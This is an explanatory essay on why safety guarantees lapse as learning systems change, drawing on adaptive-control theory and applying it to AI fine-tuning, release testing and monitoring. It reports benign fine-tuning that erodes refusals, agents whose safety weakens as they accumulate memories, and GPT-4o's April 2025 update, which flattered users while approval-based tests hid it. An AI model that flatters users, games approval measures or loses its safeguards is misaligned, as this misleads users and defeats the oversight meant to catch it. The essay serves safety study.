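# Why safety guarantees expire when a learning system keeps changing

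## What a guarantee about a learning system covers

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will stay within safe limits as long as stated conditions hold. Whether the claim rests on a mathematical proof or on test results, it is about a particular system, and learning changes that system. A robot arm may retune itself while it runs, and a company may train its language model further after the safety testers have finished. After enough of these changes, a safety test passed earlier may no longer describe the system people are using.

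Engineers in adaptive control, the field that builds controllers which retune themselves in operation, have worked on versions of this question since the 1950s. They have proofs that certain self-tuning machines stay under control, and a well-documented collection of failures. Much of what they learned concerns which conditions a proof needs and what happens when a condition isn't met.

### The feedback loop, and what adaptation adds

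Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. The controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into commands to it. In a car with cruise control, the car is the plant. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes a controller that measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle, mostly to make up for changes in the slope of the road. The speed the driver sets is the reference, and the slope is a disturbance, an influence on the plant that the controller does not command. The car and the controller form a feedback loop, because the measured speed affects the throttle command and the command changes the speed.

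A speed controller's gain is the amount of throttle it adds for each km/h of missing speed, and the right value depends on the vehicle's weight. An engineer can pick one compromise value for a family car and leave it alone, but this works less well for trucks. *Recursive Least Squares with Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, by Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng, reports that a heavy truck's mass can vary by as much as 400%, depending on the load, and cites road experiments in which controllers with fixed gains performed poorly under such changes.

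An adaptive controller adds an identifier, which estimates the unknown parameters from data collected during the drive, and an adaptive law, which changes the controller's own parameters in response. Some designs skip the identifier and correct the gains directly from the speed error. For the truck, identification is mostly Newton's second law. The net force from the engine, brakes and air resistance, divided by the mass, gives the acceleration, with a separate term for the slope. Vahidi and colleagues tested their estimator with data from a Freightliner truck on a twelve-kilometre stretch of highway near San Diego, reducing the trailer's load in stages from full to empty. The estimator found the mass to within 5%, provided the driving was varied enough to be informative.

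The extra parts make the mathematics much harder. *Regret Analysis* (2025), which compares machine learning with adaptive control, points to the reason. In adaptive control, unlike in ordinary online regression, the incoming data depend on the current estimate. If the system's estimate of the truck's weight is wrong, it sends the wrong throttle command, which moves the truck, and that movement is the next data point. An error in the estimate can therefore distort the data needed to correct it.

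### Proving that the loop stays under control

The basic property engineers want from such a loop is stability. An equilibrium is a state in which the system would rest if left alone, and it is stable if a small enough push causes only small deviations from then on. In symbols, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|x(0)\| < \delta$ implies $\|x(t)\| \le \varepsilon$ for all $t \ge 0$, where $x$ is the deviation from equilibrium. If the system also returns to rest, engineers call it asymptotically stable. Many theorems about adaptive controllers guarantee only that the signals stay bounded, meaning that speed, throttle and gains never grow without limit.

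The standard way to prove that a system will stay near equilibrium comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published it in 1892. It requires finding a quantity that behaves like energy: it must be zero at equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increase as the system moves. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2010) uses the example of a pendulum with friction, whose mechanical energy meets these conditions. Friction drains the energy and nothing replaces it, so the swing cannot grow. The proof doesn't require solving the equation of motion.

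With an adaptive controller the trick is to count ignorance as part of the energy. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, works through a plant simple enough to follow by hand, and it fits the car on a flat road. Let the speed $v$ obey

$$\dot v = -a v + b u,$$

where $u$ is the engine force, $b$ is one over the mass and $a$ represents drag. The designer knows neither $a$ nor $b$. What the designer can write down is a reference model, the response the car ought to have to the set speed $r$:

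$$\dot v_m = -a_m v_m + b_m r, \qquad a_m > 0.$$

The controller commands $u = \theta_1 r - \theta_2 v$. Some pair of gains $\theta_1^*, \theta_2^*$ would make the car match the model exactly, but calculating them requires the weight. So let $e = v - v_m$ be the tracking error and define

$$V = \tfrac12\left[e^2 + \tfrac{b}{\gamma}(\theta_1 - \theta_1^*)^2 + \tfrac{b}{\gamma}(\theta_2 - \theta_2^*)^2\right].$$

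This $V$ adds up the speed error and the errors in the two gains, and $\gamma > 0$ sets how fast the controller adapts. Now choose the adaptive law

$$\dot\theta_1 = -\gamma r e, \qquad \dot\theta_2 = \gamma v e.$$

In the derivative of $V$, every term that contains an unknown gain cancels, leaving $\dot V = -a_m e^2$, which is never positive. $V$ therefore never exceeds its starting value, so the speed error and both gains stay bounded forever. If the set speed is bounded, one can also show that the speed error goes to zero.

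The proof does not require the gains to reach their correct values. The survey *Adaptive Systems* (2014) reports a simulation of a similar first-order plant in which the gains settled on wrong values without affecting the output. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, treat this as a strength of the method. For an engineer it is, because a controller can be safe before it has finished learning. It also means good tracking is weak evidence that the controller has learned anything correctly.

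### The conditions in the theorem

This derivation assumes that the weight and the drag stay constant, that more engine force makes the car go faster (so $b$ is positive), and that the equation for $\dot v$ is complete, with no hills and no lag between the pedal and the wheels. If any of these assumptions fails, the cancellation no longer yields the result.

Theorems for larger classes of plants have the same form. Åström presents one, published by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines in 1980, for a controller that works in discrete time steps. The theorem assumes that the designer knows the delay between a command and its effect, an upper limit on how many past inputs and outputs the plant's next output depends on, and whether more input pushes the output up or down. It also assumes that the plant has stable zeros, which roughly means that holding the output on target never requires commands that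 grow without limit. If all four conditions hold, the inputs and outputs stay bounded, and the controller converges to the one that keeps fluctuations in the output smallest.

Annaswamy and Fradkov list nearly the same requirements for continuous-time designs. The limit on the plant's complexity is probably the hardest to meet in practice. A real truck's tires flex, and its engine takes time to respond. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that designers sometimes leave such dynamics out on purpose to simplify the computation.

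A guarantee about a learning system generally has the form "if A, B and C hold, then the signals stay bounded". People tend to remember only the conclusion. Even readers who keep the conditions in mind can misread the guarantee in two ways.

In a theorem of this form, "bounded" means only that some limit exists, and the limit can be far too large to be useful. Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg, the engineer tuned the initial gains for 1,000 kg, drag is negligible, and $a_m = b_m = 0.5$ per second. Both gains should be 750, but they start at 500. The car and the model start at rest. Since $V$ never rises, the speed error can never exceed $\sqrt{2V(0)}$, which for $\gamma = 1$ (in metres, kilograms and seconds) is about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. If the adaptation is a hundred times slower, the guaranteed limit becomes 329 km/h, which is correct but too large to support an argument that the car is safe.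 With no adaptation at all, the same car lags the model by at most 4.4 m/s (16 km/h) when the driver sets 30 m/s from a standstill.

The other mistake is to conclude that a system has become dangerous because a condition failed. Put the car on a hill. The slope adds a constant push $d$ to the acceleration, and the calculation now gives

$$\dot V = -a_m e^2 + e d.$$

This is positive whenever $e$ lies between zero and $d/a_m$. On a 3% climb, that covers speeds up to about 0.6 m/s below the model's. Within that band $V$ can increase, so the argument that everything stays bounded no longer holds. This does not show that the car will misbehave, because the proof established only that its conditions are sufficient for the result, not that the result fails without them. MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point about Lyapunov's theorem in general, noting that a system is not proved unstable when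 a candidate function fails the test.

For example, a damped pendulum stops losing energy for an instant at each end of its swing, when its velocity is zero, so Lyapunov's basic theorem shows only that the swing never grows, not that the pendulum comes to rest. LaSalle's invariance principle, a sharper tool, proves that it does.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe persistent excitation as necessary and sufficient for learning a system's unknown parameters. Persistent excitation means that signals stay varied enough to determine all of those parameters. Without it, an engineer can conclude that the method gives no general assurance of accurate learning. Most safety theorems give only sufficient conditions. When one of these fails, the engineer can conclude only that a reason for confidence is gone, and must look for another. Whether to keep the machine running in the meantime depends on what else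 is known about it and how bad a failure would be.

### How the field came to write guarantees this way

The early work came out of flight control. Autopilots with fixed gains could not handle the full range of speeds and altitudes at which 1950s jet aircraft flew, and in 1958 Whitaker and colleagues published a self-tuning scheme built on what became known as the MIT rule, an early form of gradient descent. Åström calls these years "the brave era" and describes the working method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, judge the X-15 research aircraft, one of the first to carry an adaptive controller, largely a success apart from one flight. According to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the X-15-3, the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system, went out of control on November 15, 1967 at 230,000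 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Parks had published an adaptive law derived from Lyapunov's method in 1966, and through the 1970s proofs of stability gradually replaced the heuristics. But Egardt showed in 1979 that small disturbances could destabilize adaptive laws, and Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982 that dynamics missing from the model could have a similar effect. Much of the work in the 1980s went into modified laws that tolerate such imperfections. These laws usually guarantee only that errors stay in proportion to the disturbance, whereas the older theorems guaranteed that errors would vanish.

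### The same terms for AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and they correspond to a controller's parameters. Training adjusts the weights to improve performance on some data or task. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In a frozen deployment, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so it resembles a controller with fixed gains. The developer adapts it by periodically releasing a new version. Continual learning, in which a model's weights change from experience while it is in use, is much closer to adaptive control. The two fields also share some history. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes how researchers connected the temporal difference algorithm, an early method for learning from a stream of experience, to adaptive control soon after the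 algorithm was invented.

Control theory's stability proofs have carried over to learning systems much less well than its vocabulary. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that control engineers who use deep neural networks have usually adjusted only the outer layer of weights, because the Lyapunov argument still works when the inner layers are fixed. They found very few results for networks whose inner layers also adapt, and few stability proofs for controllers based on reinforcement learning. Training a language model changes billions of weights in its inner layers, usually with no reference model to compare against and no equation for the system being controlled, which would have to include the users.

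AI developers therefore rely on evaluations, sets of tests that measure what a particular version of a system can do or tends to do. Evaluations cover only the cases that someone ran, plus whatever one is willing to infer from them, whereas a theorem covers every path the system could take while its conditions hold. To make that inference explicit, some researchers recommend a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require a safety case to specify its scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid. These conditions serve the same purpose as those in the control theorems, but the argument built on them relies on judgment instead of algebra. Their illustrative example allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, along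 with a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

### Three ways a guarantee expires

A guarantee expires when one of its conditions fails or when the system it described has changed. The system may still be safe, but we can no longer cite the old proof or test to show that it is. This can happen in three ways, which call for different repairs.

The surroundings may change while the system stays the same. A cruise controller tuned and tested on an empty truck controls a vehicle several times as heavy when the truck is fully loaded, even though no number in the controller has changed. Similarly, an operator may connect a language model with frozen weights to a payment system, or users may discover a new way around its safeguards. The old tests may still be good in these cases, but someone needs to run them again under the new conditions.

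The evidence for a guarantee may also never have covered the case in question. Vahidi and colleagues are open about the limits of their truck estimator. They had no model for converting brake pressure into braking force, so they excluded the data recorded while the service brakes were on. Their model of the truck also left out the dynamics of gear shifts, and it matched the measurements poorly while the driver changed gear. The 5% figure is a real result, but it did not cover braking even when it was published. Repeating the same experiment would produce the same reassuring figure, so closing the gap requires a new experiment or a narrower claim.

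Finally, the system itself may change. After fine-tuning a model, developers need to test the new version to find out how much of the earlier evaluation still applies. Fine-tuning at least involves a decision, a date and a version number. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters continually without any of these, and it can do so while every speed reading looks normal.

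## Parameter drift while performance stays good

Parameter drift is a slow change in a system's internal parameters that does not show up in its measured performance. Ioannou and Sun (1995), in *Robust Adaptive Control*, give an example small enough to check by hand, in which the controller's gain grows without limit even as the disturbance fades and the error shrinks toward zero.

### A shrinking error and a growing gain

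The plant has a single state $x$, which the controller is supposed to hold at zero:

$$\dot x = x + u + d.$$

Left alone, this plant is unstable, because any deviation feeds its own growth. The controller pushes back with $u = -kx$ and raises its gain for as long as any error remains:

$$\dot k = x^2.$$

Together these give $\dot x = (1-k)x + d$, so any fixed gain above 1 stabilizes the plant. The designer doesn't need to know this threshold, since the gain climbs until it is high enough. We can confirm this with a Lyapunov argument like the one for the car, using $V = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (k-2)^2$. Its derivative is $\dot V = -x^2 + xd$. Without a disturbance ($d = 0$), this is never positive, so the error goes to zero and the gain settles at a finite value.

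Now apply the disturbance

$$d(t) = 5(1+t)^{-1/5} - (1+t)^{-2/5} - 0.4(1+t)^{-7/5}.$$

Starting from $x = 1$ and $k = 5$, the exact solution is

$$x(t) = (1+t)^{-2/5}, \qquad k(t) = 5(1+t)^{1/5}.$$

Differentiating $k$ gives $(1+t)^{-4/5}$, which is $x^2$, as the adaptive law requires. Putting both expressions into the plant equation gives back $d$.

| Time (s) | Disturbance $d$ | Error $x$ | Gain $k$ |
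|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 31 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 356 | 1.45 | 0.095 | 16.2 |
| 99,999 | 0.49 | 0.010 | 50.0 |

The gain is a running total of the squared error, so it never decreases. Here the error dies out too slowly for that total to be finite, so the gain grows without bound. Since $xd \le \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 d^2$, the same $V$ shows that the total squared error can't exceed $2V(0)$ plus the total squared disturbance. The gain therefore stays bounded if the total squared disturbance is finite. In the example, the disturbance goes to zero, but its square still adds up to infinity. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the mechanism as windup, in which the adaptive law accumulates error and a disturbance can keep the accumulation going forever.

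In the plant as written, a huge gain does no harm. Real actuators take time to respond, though, so suppose the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each. With the gain held fixed, the loop's behavior depends on the roots of $(s-1)(0.1s+1)^2 + k = 0$, which expands to

$$0.01s^3 + 0.19s^2 + 0.8s + (k-1) = 0.$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for whether such roots mean decay or growth, the loop is stable when $k > 1$ and $0.19 \times 0.8 > 0.01(k-1)$, so the upper limit is $k = 16.2$. The original drift path reaches this limit at an estimated $t = 356$, though the lags would alter the path somewhat. Beyond the limit, the plant oscillates about every 0.7 seconds with growing swings, which add to the squared error and push the gain higher still.

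An operator watching only $x$ would have seen the controller improve for nearly six minutes, as the error fell by 90%. Over that time, the gain rose from less than a third of the value at which the loop becomes unstable to that limit. Someone watching a plot of $k$ could have seen the limit approaching, but only if they knew about the lags and had worked out where it was.

This disturbance is contrived, since it comes from choosing $x$ and $k$ first and then solving for $d$. But drift doesn't require such a careful setup, and Rohrs and colleagues produced it in simulations in the 1980s. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, a 1984 paper by Ioannou and Kokotovic, lists it among five ways an adaptive loop can become unstable. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports a simulation inspired by wing rock, a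 rolling oscillation in aircraft. Under a persistent disturbance, the controller kept its outputs well regulated while its four adaptive parameters, which stayed bounded without the disturbance, grew without bound. Engineers have remedies, including leakage (a steady pull on the parameters toward fixed values) and projection (a hard limit on their values). But *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) still calls drift a well-known practical limitation of adaptive control.

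Part of the problem is that designers require only that the parameters stay bounded. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, complain that many papers claim the whole system is stable after proving only that the plant's state behaves well. In Ioannou and Sun's example, the parameters don't even stay bounded, and this can't be seen from the plant's state.

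### What harmless training data does to refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A company that later fine-tunes such a model on medical questions or computer code will usually test it only on those tasks. The fine-tuning objective doesn't cover refusals, so the model's tendency to refuse can change. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning when the new data contain nothing harmful. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that benign fine-tuning can make a leading model more willing to help with harmful requests.

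In one of the broader recent comparisons, Seth and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models with three to eight billion weights one pass of training on harmless data from up to five domains, for 16 combinations of model and domain. They averaged the models' refusal rates over seven sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the change in this average after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
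|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but no one could have predicted the size of the drop from the training domain alone. Training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The refusal rate also depended heavily on the benchmark. After medical training, the Llama 8B model refused about 80% of the prompts in HarmBench and 22% of those in AdvBench.

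Seth and colleagues also describe a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions, which is closer to drift in the control engineer's sense. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that cited protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The published fair-lending percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which would fit a test of 24 prompts and a drop from two refusals to none. The increase in biased justifications is more substantial than the drop in refusals, and the general safety benchmark barely reflected it.

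Image generators show a similar pattern. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) used only harmless pictures to fine-tune image models that earlier training had made safer. Many of the models went back to producing unsafe images, though image quality stayed high. For instance, a company might remove a model's ability to draw nudity and later accidentally restore it by tuning the model on photographs of classical sculpture.

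### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers find large safety losses from benign fine-tuning and others find almost none. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the models' average scores on AdvBench stayed between 1.00 and 1.13, close to where they started.

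Wang and colleagues think a training example's effect on safety depends on how far it pushes the model away from what it would have done anyway. An aligned model already answers a request for a soup recipe, so training it to answer doesn't change what it refuses. But aligned models also refuse some harmless requests because the wording looks alarming. Training a model to answer those teaches it to stop refusing, and this may carry over to requests it should refuse.

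To test this, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions and kept the original harmless answers as training targets. When they scattered four keywords through each instruction, the Llama 8B model initially refused 91% of the instructions, and after training it failed to refuse 69% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. When they put the same four keywords in a block at the end, it initially refused 94%, but after training it failed to refuse only 5% of the harmful prompts. They argue that the model could learn to ignore a block in a predictable place without changing its general tendency to refuse. With a single scattered keyword, the model initially refused only 33% of the instructions, and after training it failed to refuse 11% of the harmful prompts. Each figure comes from one training run, though the gap between 69% and 5% is probably too wide to be noise.

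They then built a dataset by rewriting whole instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them. An automated content filter flagged none of it as harmful. Training on it raised the AdvBench scores of the three models to between 2.08 and 2.82. The one model they checked refused 3.5% of ordinary held-out instructions, up from 3.0%, so a developer testing everyday use would have noticed no change.

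This account explains why ordinary Alpaca data can be nearly harmless, but it does not obviously explain the 40-point drop that Seth and colleagues found after training the same Llama 8B model on a different set of general instructions. Some of the gap may come from whether each team measured refusals or harm, because a model can stop using refusal phrases without becoming very helpful to a criminal. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, 94% of responses to harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase, yet the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5.

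The strength of the training also matters. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinarily fine-tuned model's share of unsafe responses rose from 53% to 80% as they increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They also report that 67% of Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe after training on grade-school math, the domain in which Seth and colleagues found the smallest losses. The two studies used different models, training settings and judges. Peng and colleagues also mainly compare ordinary fine-tuning with various defenses rather than with the untuned model, so that comparison shows how often models responded unsafely after training, not how much the training added.

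The kind of model may matter too. Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. For WildGuard, the rate at which harmful prompts succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with increases on all four benchmarks. Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 85% to 0% on a set of 20 prompts, but the tuned model didn't comply with any of them. Its outputs were incoherent, and the measured distance between its internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. That looks more like a broken model, or perhaps a failed training run, than a gradual loss of caution, and anyone who tried the model would have noticed. On the same 20 prompts, the third model, LlamaGuard, refused more often after tuning than before.

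Published fine-tuned models show milder safety losses. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared models from public repositories with the instruction-tuned versions of the same base models. In a Llama family with one billion weights, safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average. That average covers eight models, including the base model before any instruction tuning, and the sample deliberately includes variants designed to be unsafe. Excluding only the base model reduces the average loss to 3.1 points. One fine-tuned model scored 6.2 points safer than the instruction-tuned version, and a Qwen family showed no average loss.

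Benign fine-tuning can remove a large share of a model's refusals or leave them almost untouched, and the content of the training data doesn't reliably predict which will happen. Developers therefore can't update an old safety score by subtracting a standard amount. Someone has to test the tuned model, preferably with prompts from the field where people will use it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

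The best-documented case in a widely used product involved sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

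The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model based on the user data.

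Those A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. By OpenAI's description, they draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get good ratings of the same kind. A model trained this way will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not it has become more useful. In Ioannou and Sun's example, the performance measure gave no information about the gain, but here training had probably raised the measure while making the problem worse.

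Unlike classic drift, this shift came with a single release, and OpenAI noticed it within days. The company changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This was possible because the old version was still available and someone was watching for problems. A harm that was harder to see in users' conversations could have lasted much longer.

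### Agents that change themselves

Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools, can change without a new release because they store lessons from past work or write new tools for themselves. Their behavior may change from week to week even if their weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that such agents' safety alignment weakened as they accumulated memories, and that they introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. OpenAI reported a milder effect in its account of the GPT-4o update. In some cases users' stored memories made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

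An evaluation of an agent's weights does not cover changes to its memory or tools. To check for drift, an evaluator could run the same prompts through the current agent and a copy with its original memory and tools. This requires saving the original state and choosing dates for the comparison.

### Ten small steps past a release gate

Even a developer who tests every version for the right property can miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the previous one. Suppose the first version of a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and each of ten updates adds half a percentage point, so the last version complies with 7%. Before each release, the developer runs a statistical test and blocks the update if the new version is significantly worse than the previous one.

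For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two compliance rates. The squared difference in the denominator is what makes small steps expensive to detect.

| Updates since the first version | Harmful compliance | Prompts per version to detect the change from 2% |
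|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3,800 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 1,100 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 270 |

A developer who tests each update on 270 prompts has about a 6% chance of flagging the first update as worse than its predecessor, and a slightly smaller chance with each later one. An update that changed nothing would be flagged 2.5% of the time. All ten updates could easily pass, even though the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting that the last version is worse than the first by comparing those two on the same prompts.

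The calculation assumes a separate random sample of prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same prompts and comparing their answers pair by pair often reduces the number of prompts needed. Repeating the test at every release increases the chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer should set a stricter threshold for each test or plan the whole series in advance. The same judge must also grade both versions. If the grading software has changed, the developer must regrade the old model's answers, and may have to keep the old model usable to generate new answers.

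The natural reference for measuring drift is the last version that went through the full safety assessment, because the guarantee describes that version. Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor still helps identify which update caused a problem. A fixed ceiling, such as 3% harmful compliance, also helps because a series of small changes can't move it. A developer who changes a model's behavior on purpose may want a new reference, which is reasonable if the new version gets its own full assessment. Without that assessment, changing the reference means that earlier drift is no longer counted.

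None of this would have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had no sycophancy score to compare with anything.

### Looking inside the system

For the controller, the remedy was to monitor $k$ as well as $x$. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but researchers can record how far its weights move during training, or how its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input) change. These measurements could reveal drift that isn't visible in the outputs if they gave warning before behavior changed, or in cases the behavioral tests didn't cover.

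Peng and colleagues argue that neither weights nor activations are enough alone. Consider one layer of a network with weights $W$, incoming activations $h$ and output $y = f(Wh)$. For small changes,

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0),$$

where the subscript 0 marks values before fine-tuning and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The output can change because the layer's weights changed or because different activations arrived from the layers below. Someone who monitors only this layer's weights will miss the term with $\Delta h$. Someone who checks activations on a few reference prompts learns little about prompts with different activations.

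The algebra is right for a single layer, but it proves less for a whole network. Given the same input text, activations can change only if weights in some earlier layer changed. If no weights change, the model behaves exactly as before, so a cryptographic checksum is a good test of whether anyone has altered them. Judging the effect of a change is harder, because small changes across many layers can add up to a large effect and some large changes may not matter.

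Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from their refusal-eroding data with those from ordinary training on the same answers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Over the complete matrices they examined, the similarity was 0.62, so the damaging update looked much like the harmless one. Among the 5% of entries where the two updates differed most, the similarity was −0.06, and the damaging update was slightly closer to updates from openly harmful training (0.13 against 0.04 for one harmful dataset, 0.23 against 0.20 for another). But selecting the entries that differ most almost guarantees a lower similarity. The method also requires a matching harmless training run, which a company fine-tuning its own model won't normally have.

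Hossain and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that the arrangement of a guard model's activations predicts its safety behavior better than the distance those activations have moved. Distance was a bad guide in their results, since WildGuard's activations moved least of the three models, yet its refusals fell from 35% to 5%. But two of the measures they prefer also do poorly on WildGuard. The Fisher score, which describes how cleanly the activations separate harmful from harmless prompts, rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. CKA, which compares the overall pattern of activations before and after tuning, with 1 meaning the same pattern, was 0.83 for both WildGuard and LlamaGuard, even though LlamaGuard's refusals rose from 5% to 15%. The 20 prompts behind each refusal rate are too few to show which measure is best, but the results don't support relying on either the Fisher score or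 CKA to detect a loss of safety.

So far, internal monitoring is a reasonable way to decide when to test again, but it is a poor substitute for testing. It can reveal that something has changed between scheduled evaluations. In these studies, the researchers recognized the harmful changes by reading or grading the models' answers to harmful prompts, then looked for a matching internal signal. Monitoring $k$ was useful because an engineer could calculate that the loop would fail at 16.2, but nobody has derived a corresponding limit for CKA or for how far a model's weights have moved.

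## Behavior the safety model leaves out

The gain limit of 16.2 in the drift example accounted for the actuator's two lags, but the equations for a real machine never include everything. Control engineers call the real behavior missing from a guarantee's model "unmodeled dynamics". In the early 1980s, four researchers at MIT argued that such behavior made the published adaptive controllers too unreliable for practical use.

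### A plant with a fast part missing from the model

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, made their case with this plant:

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u.$$

Here $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time, so the factor $2/(s+1)$ on its own means $\dot y = -y + 2u$, an equation of the same form as the one for the car. The designer knows about this factor but not the other. Leaving the other out looks reasonable because it describes a lag about fifteen times faster than the rest of the plant and makes almost no difference for slow commands.

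The reference model is $3/(s+3)$. The controller commands $u = k_r r + k_y y$ and adjusts its gains by the same law as the cruise controller with $\gamma = 1$:

$$\dot k_r = -re, \qquad \dot k_y = -ye,$$

where $e$ is again the tracking error. If the fast factor didn't exist, gains of $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$ would match the model exactly, and the Lyapunov proof would keep every signal bounded.

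The proof fails on the complete plant because of phase. A sine wave fed into a stable plant eventually comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, shifted in time, and engineers express the shift as an angle. At 180 degrees, the output is lowest when the input is highest, so a correction meant to reduce an error adds to it. The stability proofs of the time assumed that the plant never shifts a sine wave by more than 90 degrees. The factor $2/(s+1)$ meets this condition, but the complete plant can shift one by up to 270 degrees. Rohrs and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic because models of physical systems are least accurate about phase at high frequencies.

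Their main theorem concerns the adaptive law itself. Let $w$ be the signal that a gain multiplies. The law multiplies the error by $w$, integrates the product to get the gain, and the controller multiplies that gain by $w$ again to form the command. Suppose both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency:

$$w = b + c\sin\omega t, \qquad e = a\sin(\omega t + \varphi).$$

The product $we$ then averages $\tfrac12 ac\cos\varphi$. Unless this average is zero, integrating the product gives a gain whose size grows as $\tfrac12 ac\cos\varphi\; t$. Multiplying by $w$ again puts a sine wave into the command with amplitude $\tfrac12 ac^2\cos\varphi\; t$, which also grows, although the error has stayed the same size. If we measure each signal by the square root of its total squared value up to time $T$, the error grows like $T^{1/2}$ and the command like $T^{3/2}$. Their ratio grows in proportion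 to $T$, without bound, so the operation has what control theory calls infinite gain.

Infinite gain doesn't by itself make a loop unstable. A plain integrator, which many conventional controllers contain, also has infinite gain under this definition. Rohrs and colleagues therefore needed another argument, which they describe as somewhat heuristic, to explain how the growth could cause instability. If the plant and controller together shift the sine wave by 180 degrees, the growing command reinforces the error that produced it. At other frequencies, the gains may drift until the feedback is too strong for the part of the plant that the designer left out of the model.

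They checked both arguments in simulation, starting from $k_r = 1.14$ and $k_y = -0.65$.

| Reference input | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | No instability seen in 20 seconds |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
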